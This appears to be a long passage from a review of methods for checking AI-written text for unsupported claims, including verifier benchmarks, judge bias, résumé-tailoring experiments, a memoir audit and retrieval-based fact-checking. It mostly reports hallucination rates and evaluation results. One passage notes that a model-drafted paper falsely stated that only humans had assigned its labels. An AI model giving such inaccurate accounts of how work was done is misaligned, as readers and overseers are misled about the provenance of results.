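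GauntletScore is stricter than Readers A and B because it counts a claim as supported only at its highest level of certainty. This helped most on news summaries that were mostly right but contained one wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two people swapped. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims in these summaries, while Reader A caught 21. A résumé with one inflated job title is similar. On Wikipedia sentences, the strictness made results worse, and GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for Reader A.

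Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and they keep its code and the identities of its readers secret. But they froze the system before testing, ran the full test only once and published the system's verdict on every claim, so others can recompute the score.

### What these rates mean for one document

Suppose a text contains 40 claims, 4 of them unsupported. Readers A and B each accept about 89% of supported claims and flag about 67% of unsupported ones. Used alone, either would on average catch 4 × 0.67 = 2.7 of the unsupported claims and miss 1.3. It would also raise about 36 × 0.11 = 4 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. If its errors are independent, the chance of catching all four is 0.67⁴, or about 20%.

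The table compares this with the stricter checkers, using their rates on the 2,992-claim sample.

| Checker | False alarms expected | Unsupported claims caught | Unsupported claims missed | Chance of catching all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A or B | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 20% |
| GauntletScore | 6.3 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Reader C | 7.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 40% |

A verifier's errors within one document probably aren't independent. A verifier that interprets "helped run" loosely in one line is likely to interpret "assisted with" loosely in the next. This correlation raises both the chance of catching all four inventions and the chance of missing all four.

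The rates also vary widely between kinds of text. Reader A caught 79% of the unsupported claims in the largest dataset but only 37% in the news summaries. At 37%, the chance of catching all four falls below 2%. Without a test on résumés, it is unclear where in this range the rate for résumés would fall.

### Errors in the labels

Some apparent verifier errors are due to faults in the benchmarks. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and had four general models judge each claim. People re-examined a claim if at least one model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning passed three further automatic checks. Of the 344 claims they re-examined, 117 (6.7% of all claims collected) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The true figures could be higher, since nobody re-examined a label that all four models agreed with.

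One ambiguous claim depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" meant the same football club. Both can refer to Manchester United, but the document didn't explain this, and a labeller who doesn't follow football may not know it. Résumés contain many similar cases, such as a degree that is abbreviated in one place and written in full in another.

Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous claims changed the ranking. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The labels for the CNN news summaries were particularly poor. The sample initially contained 47 unsupported claims from that dataset, but only 21 remained after the clean-up. GauntletScore's largest lead was on this dataset, so that lead is weaker evidence than it looks.

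### Sums and steps of reasoning

Some claims require the verifier to combine several facts. If a résumé lists one job from 2012 to 2016 and another from 2018 to 2021, a claim of "ten years of experience" is false, but no single line contradicts it. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck did much worse than o1 on two datasets that require this kind of reasoning. Training a small verifier on synthetic multi-step examples improved its results on those datasets without hurting its results on others.

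Another remedy is to make a small verifier write out its reasoning before it answers. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to do this, and it scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact. A version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%, so this very small model apparently needed the written reasoning. Not all small verifiers do, since MiniCheck, which is much larger than this model, scores 77.4% without it.

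ThinknCheck was trained on examples from LLM-AggreFact's development set, so the benchmark's texts resemble its training data. A collection of scientific claims is a better test of how it handles unfamiliar material. ThinknCheck scored 64.7% on that collection, while MiniCheck scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. The verdict-only version of ThinknCheck scored 21.7%, so far below guessing that something besides weak reasoning probably went wrong.

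Arithmetic remained a problem. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half of them with a wrong answer. ThinknCheck judged 52.2% correctly and MiniCheck 51.3%. Adding scientific and arithmetic examples to the training data raised ThinknCheck's accuracy to 61.0%, which is still poor for sums that a calculator always gets right. It would be safer to extract the dates from a résumé and use ordinary software to add up the years.

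Comparing numbers without understanding the sentence doesn't work well. Hobbs and Hinson included a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. When this rule determined the verdict, it caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

### Verifiers on unfamiliar kinds of text

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on peer-review comments on scientific papers. A comment may wrongly state, for instance, that a paper tested only one model or omitted a comparison. In the PremiseCheck system, a language model that never sees the reviewed paper first rewrites each comment as a few explicit premises. A verifier then checks each premise against the paper, and the lowest premise score determines the comment's score.

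The score is how often a system ranks a randomly chosen wrong comment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%. On reviews of language-processing papers, the system scored 63.0% with Jev as its verifier, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when it read each whole comment alongside the paper. With the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck as its verifier, the system scored 54.0%.

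False alarms on correct premises caused the drop. Excluding premises about something missing from the paper, MiniCheck gave a quarter of the premises a probability below 0.3, while Jev did so for 11%. Comments had 3.3 premises on average, and rejecting one by mistake marked the whole comment as wrong. MiniCheck scored higher, at 59.5%, when it judged whole comments. Jev scored 49.9% on whole comments and improved greatly when they were split. How finely to split a text therefore depends on the verifier as well as the text.

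The wording of the question also affected the results. Details that the paper doesn't mention count against a premise when the question is whether the paper supports it, but not when the question is whether the paper contradicts it. Combining eight versions of each question raised the score from 63.1% to 65.7%.

Review comments were difficult even for the better systems. Only 4.8% of the comments on language-processing papers contained a factual error. Song and colleagues simulated a person who reads the three comments on each paper ranked most suspicious by a version that checks a whole review at once. That person would find a wrong comment in 40% of the papers that had at least one.

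### Does the verifier need to be a different model?

One reason to use a separate verifier is that a model may judge its own writing too favourably. In their list of known faults of model judges, do Rosario and Atef include this self-preference. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also mentions the risk that a judge will favour its own model family. The catalogue entry describes FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that therefore combines the scores of several judges. The original version used one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

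The strength of self-preference is uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) questions how researchers measure it. A model that rates its own summary highly may simply have written a good summary. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a judge's verdict changes when a label names the judge or another model as the writer. The simplest precaution is not to tell the verifier who wrote the text. A preference for familiar prose may matter less when the verifier compares one claim with one document than when it rates the quality of an essay.

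Different models can make the same mistakes. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, Jev was right and GPT-6 Astra wrong on 41 claims, while Astra was right and Jev wrong on 34. Their other figures imply that Jev made 100 errors and Astra 107, so both were wrong on 66 of the 495 claims. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 22. Some of the overlap must come from wrong labels, which cause correct answers to be counted as errors, and some claims are hard. Still, agreement between the two models is much weaker confirmation than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

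If the errors of GauntletScore's Readers A, B and C were independent, a simple majority vote would keep about 95% of supported claims and catch about 80% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 88%. GauntletScore reached 80.0% on that sample, compared with 79.6% for Reader C alone. The comparison is rough because GauntletScore doesn't use a simple majority vote, but a gap of about 8 points suggests that the readers often make errors on the same claims or that many labels are wrong.

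A panel can do worse than its best member. When Tamber and colleagues added o3-mini to a panel of three other judges using FaithJudge, the panel scored 80.2%, although o3-mini alone had scored 84.0%. *RoPoLL* (2026) points out that when most judges are faulty, their scores can imitate any result, so no method of combining the scores can recover the right answer without further information.

Panels still help when their members have different strengths. Song and colleagues averaged the rankings from their system and GPT-5.5, each of which checked all the comments in a review at once. The systems scored 69.0% and 67.8% separately and 71.5% together. A second verifier is worth having if its mistakes differ from the first one's, and finding out requires running both on the same labelled claims.

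### Checking without a source

Some checks use no evidence and look for signs that the model was guessing. In repeated sampling, the same model answers the same question several times. If ten versions of a psychiatrist's biography contain ten different licence numbers, the model is probably guessing the number. But all ten may describe her as licensed, because psychiatrists' biographies usually mention a licence. Repeated sampling would then flag the number but pass the claim that she is licensed, even if she isn't.

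Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to words. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) scores a statement by how much more probable it is after an introduction that announces something true than after one that announces something false. In tests on about 6,000 statements in each of eight languages, a true statement outscored a false one 78% of the time in English, but only 60% in Thai and 58% in Hindi.

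The scores can also be converted into probabilities that a statement is true. These probabilities were better calibrated in Hindi than in English, meaning they matched the actual proportion of true statements more closely, but the Hindi scores were much worse at telling true statements from false ones. When about half the statements are true, a method can be well calibrated by giving nearly every statement a probability of about 50%, but it is then useless for deciding which ones to check.

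Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true or false. This requires access to that activity, which companies that sell hosted models usually don't provide. They may not even provide word probabilities. OpenAI's interface rejected Do Rosario and Atef's request for them from GPT-6 Astra.

A general model can also judge a text from memory. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on factual passages and answers, some of them altered. The models could answer "uncertain" for half a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with about 85% in English, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. The models' training data might have covered the subjects of these texts, but it is unlikely to cover an ordinary job applicant.

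Qiu and colleagues also wrote encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of the English ones and GPT-5.4 for 92%. That answer is sensible for an unfamiliar subject, and it would be right for Ruth Adler too, but a check that returns "uncertain" for everything in her biography doesn't help her find the false licence. Without her notes, a model can't determine whether she handled payroll for 12 people or 120.

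### How often current models add unsupported claims

Verifiers can also be used to compare the models that write the text. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard that compares models' summaries of more than 7,700 articles. Vectara instructs the models to use only the article and to infer nothing. Its own verifier then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The leaderboard leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise.

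Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models were not consistently better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are the share of summaries in which the verifier flagged at least one claim. A summary with 20 claims counts as one failure whether the verifier flags one claim or ten, so a rate of 12% doesn't mean that 12% of the claims are unsupported. Models that write longer summaries also have more chances to make a mistake.

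The verifier's own errors also affect the rates. If it wrongly flagged 5% of accurate summaries, a model that never added anything would still have a rate of 5%. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested an openly available version of the verifier on human-labelled summaries and found an average balanced accuracy of 65.8%. The leaderboard now uses a commercial version, which may be better. The ranking can still show large differences between models, but a gap of one or two points could easily come from the verifier's errors.

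Summarising is also easier than writing a résumé in one important respect, because Vectara's instructions ask for a short text that keeps to the source, while a job applicant usually wants one that makes the source look as impressive as possible.

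## Experiments on résumés and life stories

Invented applicants make it easier to study how models respond to the pressure to impress. A real person's résumé may omit true details, but an invented applicant has no history outside the documents the researchers wrote. If the researchers also list credentials the applicant lacks (an absence list), they can be certain that any of those credentials a model adds is false.

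Real CVs are messier, and models sometimes fill the gaps in them. *RAGged Edges* (2024) describes an early test in which one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models worked from uploaded CVs. One CV had an empty work-history section, and the model produced ten jobs for it, ending with a current research post at Florida State University. The model drew on the person's education and publications, which made the sequence believable.

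### Ten invented applicants

Takano built ten synthetic résumés without names or contact details, and two job advertisements for each. Each résumé met about 75% of the requirements in one of its advertisements and about 45% in the other. Every advertisement also contained a planted requirement, which was a plausible certification, tool, field of experience or language level that the applicant lacked.

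Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tailored each résumé to each advertisement under three conditions. The baseline prompt neither encouraged invention nor forbade it. The second condition added a prompt guardrail, an instruction not to add unsupported facts, upgrade qualifiers, recast experience as belonging to another field, or hide gaps. In the review condition, the model received the baseline prompt and Takano corrected each draft by hand. Every combination ran three times, for a total of 180 runs.

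Because models may favour their own writing, a model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the drafts. It compared each draft with the original résumé, the claim sheet and the absence list, and recorded the unsupported claims it found.

| Condition | Drafts with at least one unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per draft |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Prompt guardrail | 50.0% | 0.92 |
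| Human review | 75.0% | 2.82 |

The drafts sent for review initially averaged 6.88 unsupported claims each, close to the baseline average. Takano removed 59% of these claims, while the guardrail reduced the average by 86%. Whether the guardrail also leaves more drafts with no unsupported claims is less certain. Of the 20 pairings of a résumé with an advertisement, the guardrail produced a higher share of such drafts in 11 and human review did in 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

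More than half of the 408 unsupported claims in the baseline drafts were entirely new. Six drafts began with an invented name and contact details. The guardrail eliminated both invented identities and dropped qualifiers. But the 60 drafts written with it still contained about 55 unsupported claims, 40 of which were new claims of the kind the prompt had explicitly forbidden.

The guarded drafts kept 99.2% of the original claims, compared with 97.6% for the baseline drafts, so the guardrail's result didn't come from making the résumés emptier. The baseline drafts' small lead in usefulness was clearest in fit with the advertisement, which Gemini scored at 4.88 out of 5 for the baseline drafts and 4.55 for the guarded drafts.

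### What the reviewer missed

Takano followed a written procedure, checking numbers first, then credentials, qualifiers, tools, boundaries between fields, gaps and finally the advertisement's requirements. Review sessions stopped after about two and a half hours to limit fatigue. The table shows how many unsupported claims of each kind Gemini found before and after the review.

| Kind | Before review | After review | Removed |
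|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Credential or other item known to be absent | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Altered claim | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| New unsupported claim | 244 | 111 | 55% |

Of the 58 drafts that contained unsupported claims, only 14 had none after review. One draft that had been clean contained an error after review, and another draft was mistakenly left unreviewed. Takano kept both in the results.

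Takano considers these removal rates a plausible lower bound because the reviewer had no software to match each line of the draft with its source. Such software would probably help, but an ordinary recruiter could easily do worse than this reviewer. The reviewer had a claim sheet and an absence list, which most recruiters lack, and knew that every advertisement contained a planted requirement.

The baseline drafts claimed the planted requirement in 47% of cases, compared with 5% with the guardrail and 2% after human review. Takano treats the drop from 5% to 2% as a particular strength of review, but it is a difference of only two drafts (3 of 57 versus 1 of 57). Drafts most often claimed planted requirements that were close to the applicant's real experience, for example by describing marketing work as employer-branding strategy.

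Human review removed every invented identity, but this is also weaker evidence for review than it seems. Takano describes the result as a guarantee that no prompt achieved, yet the guarded drafts contained no invented identities either. There were also only six to catch, and a reviewer who notices 80% of such errors would catch all six about a quarter of the time.

The guardrail was clearly better than review at eliminating invented credentials that the advertisement hadn't requested. It left none, while about one in five reviewed drafts still contained at least one. A reviewer working through the employer's requirements may pay less attention to a certificate that isn't among them.

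### Careers in two fields

Four of the applicants had worked in two fields. For each of them, Takano counted inflated or altered roles and responsibilities in 12 unreviewed, unguarded drafts.

| Applicant's fields | Altered roles and responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Design and web interfaces | 12 |
| Recruiting and marketing | 13 |
| Graphic design and IT management | 23 |
| German legal practice and localisation | 36 |

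The model tended to merge the two careers. It gave the designer the invented title "Design Engineer" and described the lawyer's practice as leading localisation programmes, which adapt products and texts for other countries. The errors increased with the distance between the fields, but there was only one résumé at each distance, so something else about the lawyer's résumé could explain the result. Career changers should still check their job titles carefully, since they have the most reason to ask a model to connect their old work with a new field.

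### How far the results can be trusted

Takano also ran the baseline prompt once for each résumé and advertisement with the newer Claude Fable 5. It still added at least one unsupported claim in 90.0% of drafts, but the average number of such claims fell to 4.65 per draft. No draft had an invented identity, and the model claimed the planted requirement in 10.5% of cases, down from 47%. These rates are approximate because there were only 20 drafts.

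The main experiment used only one reviewer, so it provides no measure of how much reviewers differ. The evidence that Gemini scored the drafts correctly is also limited. Takano judged 20 of them without seeing Gemini's verdicts and agreed with it on 17. After rechecking the disagreements, Takano concluded that Gemini had been right on 18 of the 20. This check covered only whether a draft contained any unsupported claim, so Gemini could do well on it and still miscount the claims. The averages of 6.80, 0.92 and 2.82 are therefore less certain than the percentages.

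No condition combined the guardrail with human review. If a reviewer removed each kind of error from the guarded drafts at the rates in the table above, about 0.4 unsupported claims per draft would remain. The true figure could be higher, because claims that survive the guardrail may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who rarely finds errors may stop looking closely.

### Checks written as rules

Some false details are plainly impossible. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, came out in 2022, so nobody could have used it in a job that ended in 2021. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) combined checks for such errors with a prompt guardrail and an evaluator model. They tested the system on 25 synthetic résumés containing 42 jobs, using five advertisements designed to provoke mistakes.

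The date check uses a table of technologies and their release years. The software adds these years and the applicant's employment dates to the prompt, and tells the model not to list a technology under a job that ended before the technology was released. Although the rule is fixed, it works only if the model follows the instruction.

The check on technology names relies less on the model. It covers 257 services from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and from systems that companies run themselves. If the rewritten description of a job contains a platform that the original didn't, the software restores the original text and tries again. A platform's name alone triggers this. Without one, the software needs two matching service names, because a word such as "Lambda" can refer to an Amazon service or to a feature of the Python language. In one test, the model had replaced an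 applicant's Amazon tools with Microsoft's to suit the job advertisement.

A third check counts the jobs and bullet points, and rejects a draft if any job has lost more than one bullet point. After three failed attempts, the software fills the gaps from the original. As published, this fallback restores only the number of bullet points, although Indukuri and Agrawal state that it can't lose any content. If the model drops the second and third of six bullet points, the software adds the original fifth and sixth, so those two may appear twice while the second and third are still missing.

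The evaluator model then reads the original résumé, the new draft and the advertisement, and accepts or rejects the draft. Indukuri and Agrawal write that it checks for removed content, fit with the advertisement and a plausible improvement in the score from screening software, but they do not list a check for invented facts. Rejecting drafts for poor fit could encourage invention, since claiming a qualification the applicant lacks improves the fit.

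The table gives the average number of errors the software detected per résumé, with each model on its least random setting. All three models are small and fairly old.

| Model | No safeguards | All safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.36 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.44 | 0.12 |

Most of this apparent improvement can't count as evidence. Between 79% and 89% of the errors without safeguards were names from the wrong cloud platform, and Indukuri and Agrawal used the same code to remove these names and then to count them. The code removes every name it recognises before the count and can't count those it doesn't recognise, so the result is zero however many wrong names remain. Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge this and recommend testing the saved drafts with an independent verifier.

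The date errors are better evidence, because the defence against them is an instruction and the software counts the errors separately. They fell from 7 to 1 with GPT-4.1-nano, from 20 to 1 with GPT-4o-mini and from 19 to 1 with Llama. On GPT-4.1-nano's most random setting, they fell only from 8 to 4. But the count relies on a list of release years, so it omits anachronisms involving unlisted technologies.

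### Why the guardrail alone scored zero

With GPT-4.1-nano on its least random setting, the prompt guardrail alone reduced the detected errors from 62 to zero. All the safeguards together left three. The software that removes wrong cloud names was off in the guardrail-only test, so it did not cause the fall from 55 such names to none. The model evidently followed a clear instruction to leave the facts alone.

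The drafts could still have contained inventions despite scoring zero. The software looked for anachronisms, wrong cloud platforms, lost bullet points and changes to company names or job titles, but not for invented achievements or certificates. An invented claim such as "cut supplier costs by 15%" would have passed. In Takano's guarded drafts, new claims made up almost three-quarters of the remaining errors, and this software would have missed most of them.

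Indukuri and Agrawal argue that the guardrail wouldn't be enough with weaker models or more random settings. They may be right, but they never tested it alone under those conditions. Their indirect evidence is that date errors persisted on the random settings even with every safeguard active, including the guardrail. The difference between zero and three errors doesn't show that extra checks do harm, since two of the three were changes of job title that they consider false alarms.

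### Rules about where text comes from

A rule can also restrict which sources a model may use for each part of a résumé. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026) describes Resume Tailor, which keeps an applicant's old résumés and career records in a searchable store. Only material from the store can go into the section about a particular employer. When the store has nothing suitable, a model may write suggestions, but the software keeps them out of the finished résumé.

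Abhinav saw no invented company names in 18 runs, all for the same applicant, and didn't formally measure accuracy. The rule wouldn't prevent every alteration, because a model still rewrites the material from the store. Resume Tailor also adds some generated text to the store for later use. Unless that text stays labeled as model-written, an invention from one session could return in the next as part of the applicant's history.

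Résumés can pass at very high rates when a rule checks only a few things. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) presents 102 invented applicants in five ways each, including a version polished by a model, for a total of 510 résumés. A fixed check rejected résumés that left out facts or claimed unsupported skills from its list, and 505 passed. Only 3.3% of Takano's baseline drafts were clean, but those drafts were meant to win a job, while these rewrites were meant to preserve the facts. The fixed check also didn't look for inflated responsibilities or achievements.

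### A year of invented memories

Life stories are harder to check than synthetic résumés because no record of a real life is complete. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined a gift book of 366 first-person entries about her own life, one for each day of a leap year. OpenAI models wrote the entries in 2025 from a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, without receiving her memoirs or other records.

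Renze had AI agents compare the main scene in each entry with her two memoirs, 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, and several other sources. The agents gave each scene one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the specific scene | 12 |
| Weak | The setting or person is real but the scene is invented | 227 |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records anchors the scene | 108 |
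| Contradicted | The scene asserts something false about her life | 19 |

Renze's main measure counts a scene as a failure unless the records confirm it, and 354 of the 366 scenes (96.7%) failed. The match with Takano's baseline figure is a coincidence, since Takano knew everything about the invented applicants, while a true memory that Renze never wrote down would fail her audit. Only 19 scenes (5.2%) contradicted the records, and even some of the "weak" scenes are not proven inventions. The proportion of false scenes must lie between 5.2% and 96.7%, probably well above the lower figure, because the models had no access to her memories.

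Some falsehoods recurred through the year. The entries gave Renze children she doesn't have, made her an ocean sailor and described a car accident in adulthood, although her real accident happened when she was a teenager. The audit also flagged as false several statements about her education that Renze then confirmed were true.

Two more AI raters each checked 60 of the entries and agreed with the original pass-or-fail verdict on 95.0% and 98.3% of them. This offers limited reassurance, because a rater who failed every entry without reading it would agree about 97% of the time, and one of the two did fail every entry. Agreement on the four labels was lower, at 63.3% and 81.7%, mainly because the raters disagreed about what counts as a real setting. A model also drafted the paper, and an early version said that only humans had assigned the labels. An outside review caught the error.

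Renze then gave two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the same kind of material as the 2025 models and asked each to write entries for 60 of the days. All 120 scenes failed. The failures reflect the task more than the models, because a model asked to tell an anecdote about someone's life without being given any can only invent one or refuse.

GPT-5.4 did better when it received excerpts from Renze's records and an instruction to use only confirmed material, but 50 of its 60 scenes still failed. Some may have failed because the excerpts, which software had selected to match the day's quotation, didn't contain a suitable story. The raters also worked from selected excerpts, so they could have missed evidence that a scene was true.

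Collecting the memories first seems to work much better. *StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews people about their lives and writes autobiographies from their answers. In tests with simulated users, a judge model rated between 97.8% and 99.5% of the claims in the autobiographies as supported by the answers, depending on which model wrote them. These percentages aren't comparable with Renze's, because one false claim could ruin an otherwise accurate scene. The simulated users were models playing four people with Wikipedia pages, so the writing model may have been trained on information about them.

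### What each kind of check catches

Rules work best on things that someone can list in advance, but most of the new claims in Takano's drafts were ordinary statements about an applicant's work. A verifier can check these statements too, but tailored résumés are harder to check than most text because the model has reworded nearly everything.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested the effect of this rewording. Kaliutau changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models to judge whether the meaning was the same. In one version, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved.

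| Judge model | Rest unchanged | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

DeepSeek noticed that "often" had become "always" in one reworded passage, but it called the shift minor and approved the passage. It rejected the same passage when given the checklist, which required judges to examine each qualification, frequency and degree of certainty, and to reject any change.

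The checklist probably caused some of these improvements, but not necessarily all of them. In a sample of 24 reworded passages, 20 contained another possible change of meaning, so a judge could have rejected them for a different reason. Kaliutau also didn't test how often the checklist leads judges to reject a sound paraphrase of a whole passage. Such rejections may be a problem, since GLM, when using the checklist, rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the original only in their heading.

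People have similar trouble. Takano missed almost half of the dropped qualifiers despite checking specifically for them. Reviewers may catch even less in other settings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

The table compares the four kinds of check on personal documents. No experiment has run them all on the same drafts, so the table lists each one's strengths and weaknesses but doesn't rank them.

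| Check | Strongest on | Weakest on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Impossible dates, listed technologies, missing jobs | Invented achievements and anything not listed |
| Prompt guardrail | Invented identities, dropped qualifiers, absent credentials that the advertisement doesn't request | Plausible new claims |
| Verifier model | Single claims that it can compare directly with the source | Altered qualifiers in reworded text |
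| Human reviewer | Invented identities, planted requirements | Dropped qualifiers and plausible new claims |

A guardrail is the obvious first step because it requires almost no resources and removed more errors than the reviewer did in Takano's experiment. A simple rule could then flag every licence, certificate and degree in the draft that is missing from the source record. Plausible new claims about someone's work are the hardest to catch. Both the guardrail and the reviewer left many of them in place, so a verifier that checks each claim separately would be most useful for these.

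### Isn't some of this ordinary embellishment?

People polished their résumés long before language models existed, and many career advisers would call a generous rewording good writing. A judge that marks every such rewording as an unsupported claim could make normal editing look like fraud.

This objection is partly valid for Takano's main figures. New and altered claims are the most open to interpretation, and they make up 78% of the unsupported claims in the baseline drafts. All three disagreements between Takano and Gemini were about whether something was embellished or invented. A more lenient judge would probably have passed more drafts.

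Without those two categories, the baseline drafts would still average 1.5 errors each, consisting of invented identities, credentials and other items known to be absent, and dropped qualifiers. The guardrail also looks much better than human review on this narrower count, leaving about 3 errors in 60 drafts, compared with 24 in the 60 reviewed drafts.

*Assessing Intentional Resume Deception* (Henle, Dineen and Duffy, 2017) treats embellishment as one of three forms of résumé fraud, along with fabrication and omission. Its measure concerns misrepresentations meant to mislead recruiters. An applicant who doesn't notice that a model has changed "helped run" to "led" doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but the recruiter still gets a false impression.

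Small changes can also matter more than they seem. Indukuri and Agrawal give the change from "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst" as an example of a probable false alarm. But a former employer who confirms job titles would report a different title from the one on the résumé, and the applicant would have to explain why. Even in private writing, people can object to changes that leave the facts intact. A few of the 28 people who tried Talaei and colleagues' autobiography systems felt the text exaggerated their emotions, and some regarded this as inaccurate.

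A sensible test for borderline wording on a résumé is whether the applicant could defend it in an interview. The software in Takano's experiment then generated interview questions from the tailored résumés, so if a résumé said an applicant had led a project she only helped with, she might have to explain how she led it.

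## Tests of checks that search for evidence

An employer who receives Ruth Adler's biography without her notes has nothing to compare it with. A retrieval check searches the web or a collection of documents for evidence, then judges each claim against what it finds. It can also catch errors in the source record, such as an out-of-date licence. But the search may find nothing, or a page about someone else.

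### How a retrieval check works

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) explains the process with the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Three passages together prove it: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

The checker first writes a search query, which may just be the claim itself. A search tool then returns passages that share words with the query, passages with a similar meaning, or a mix of both. The software picks a few of these, at most eight in this study, for a judge model to read. The judge decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. A single query could easily miss the passage about Alder, because the passage and the claim share only one important word, "France".

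A checker that can search again might detect the gap and look up which country Alder is in. Pavlíček and colleagues tested four ways of organising these repeated searches. The first prompts the model after each search to identify which fact is still missing. The second generates up to three questions at the start and tracks which remain unanswered. The third is stricter and puts the answer to one question into the next, so it has to find Mira's name before it can search for where she was born. The fourth is an agent that chooses its own searches, opens passages and decides when to stop. All four have a fixed limit on the number of searches.

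The test used 293 claims and a small open-weight model. In the easy condition, the checker searched only passages that the datasets' annotators had identified as evidence. In the hard condition, it searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated, a large archive of web pages for each claim. With one search per claim, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on ordinary Wikipedia claims, from 74% to 57% on deliberately tricky ones and from 65% to 36% on claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated.

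Searching again did not recover the loss. The design that feeds one answer into the next question had already lowered scores by 14 to 23 points in the easy condition, and the other three designs made no clear difference in the hard condition. On the Wikipedia claims, a single search gave the judge complete evidence in 109 of 128 cases. The agent found complete evidence in 98 cases but passed it on in only 85. A model with nine billion parameters may be poor at investigating, so a stronger one could still gain from further searches.

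### Snippets and whole documents

SAFE, published in 2024, is an early method for checking long answers using web searches. It splits an answer into short facts, sends Google a series of queries about each one and judges the fact from the snippets, the few lines of text shown with each result. This can work when a page states the fact in one sentence, but it works less well for a summary of a scientific finding, because the conditions under which the finding holds may be spread across a whole paper.

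*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for such sentences. It first reads the whole report containing the claim, to learn what the claim means. It then writes up to five queries meant to cover different parts of the subject, fetches the documents and has a model summarise each one. Since a summary may leave out the detail that matters, the agent also writes follow-up questions for each document. If the evidence is still insufficient, it repeats the cycle once. It then gives a verdict with reasons.

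Huang and colleagues compared this agent with earlier methods on 621 sentences from 15 AI-written research reports. All the methods in the table used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Huang's team adapted GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, to check claims. The estimates in the last column follow from the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences accepted |
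|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | About 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | About 75% |
| DeepFact's agent | 83.4% | 88.2% | 20% to 25% |

DeepFact's agent beat SAFE by 27.5 points, almost entirely because SAFE raised more false alarms. SAFE rejected well over half of the supported sentences, often because the snippets didn't contain the evidence. It missed no more unsupported sentences than DeepFact's agent did. The scoring also put SAFE at a disadvantage, because a sentence failed if SAFE rejected even one fact in it.

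GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake and accepted pages that were merely on the right topic. Giving it a larger search budget changed its accuracy from 69.1% to 68.3%. Together with the results from Pavlíček and colleagues, this suggests that how closely a checker reads its documents matters more than how long it searches.

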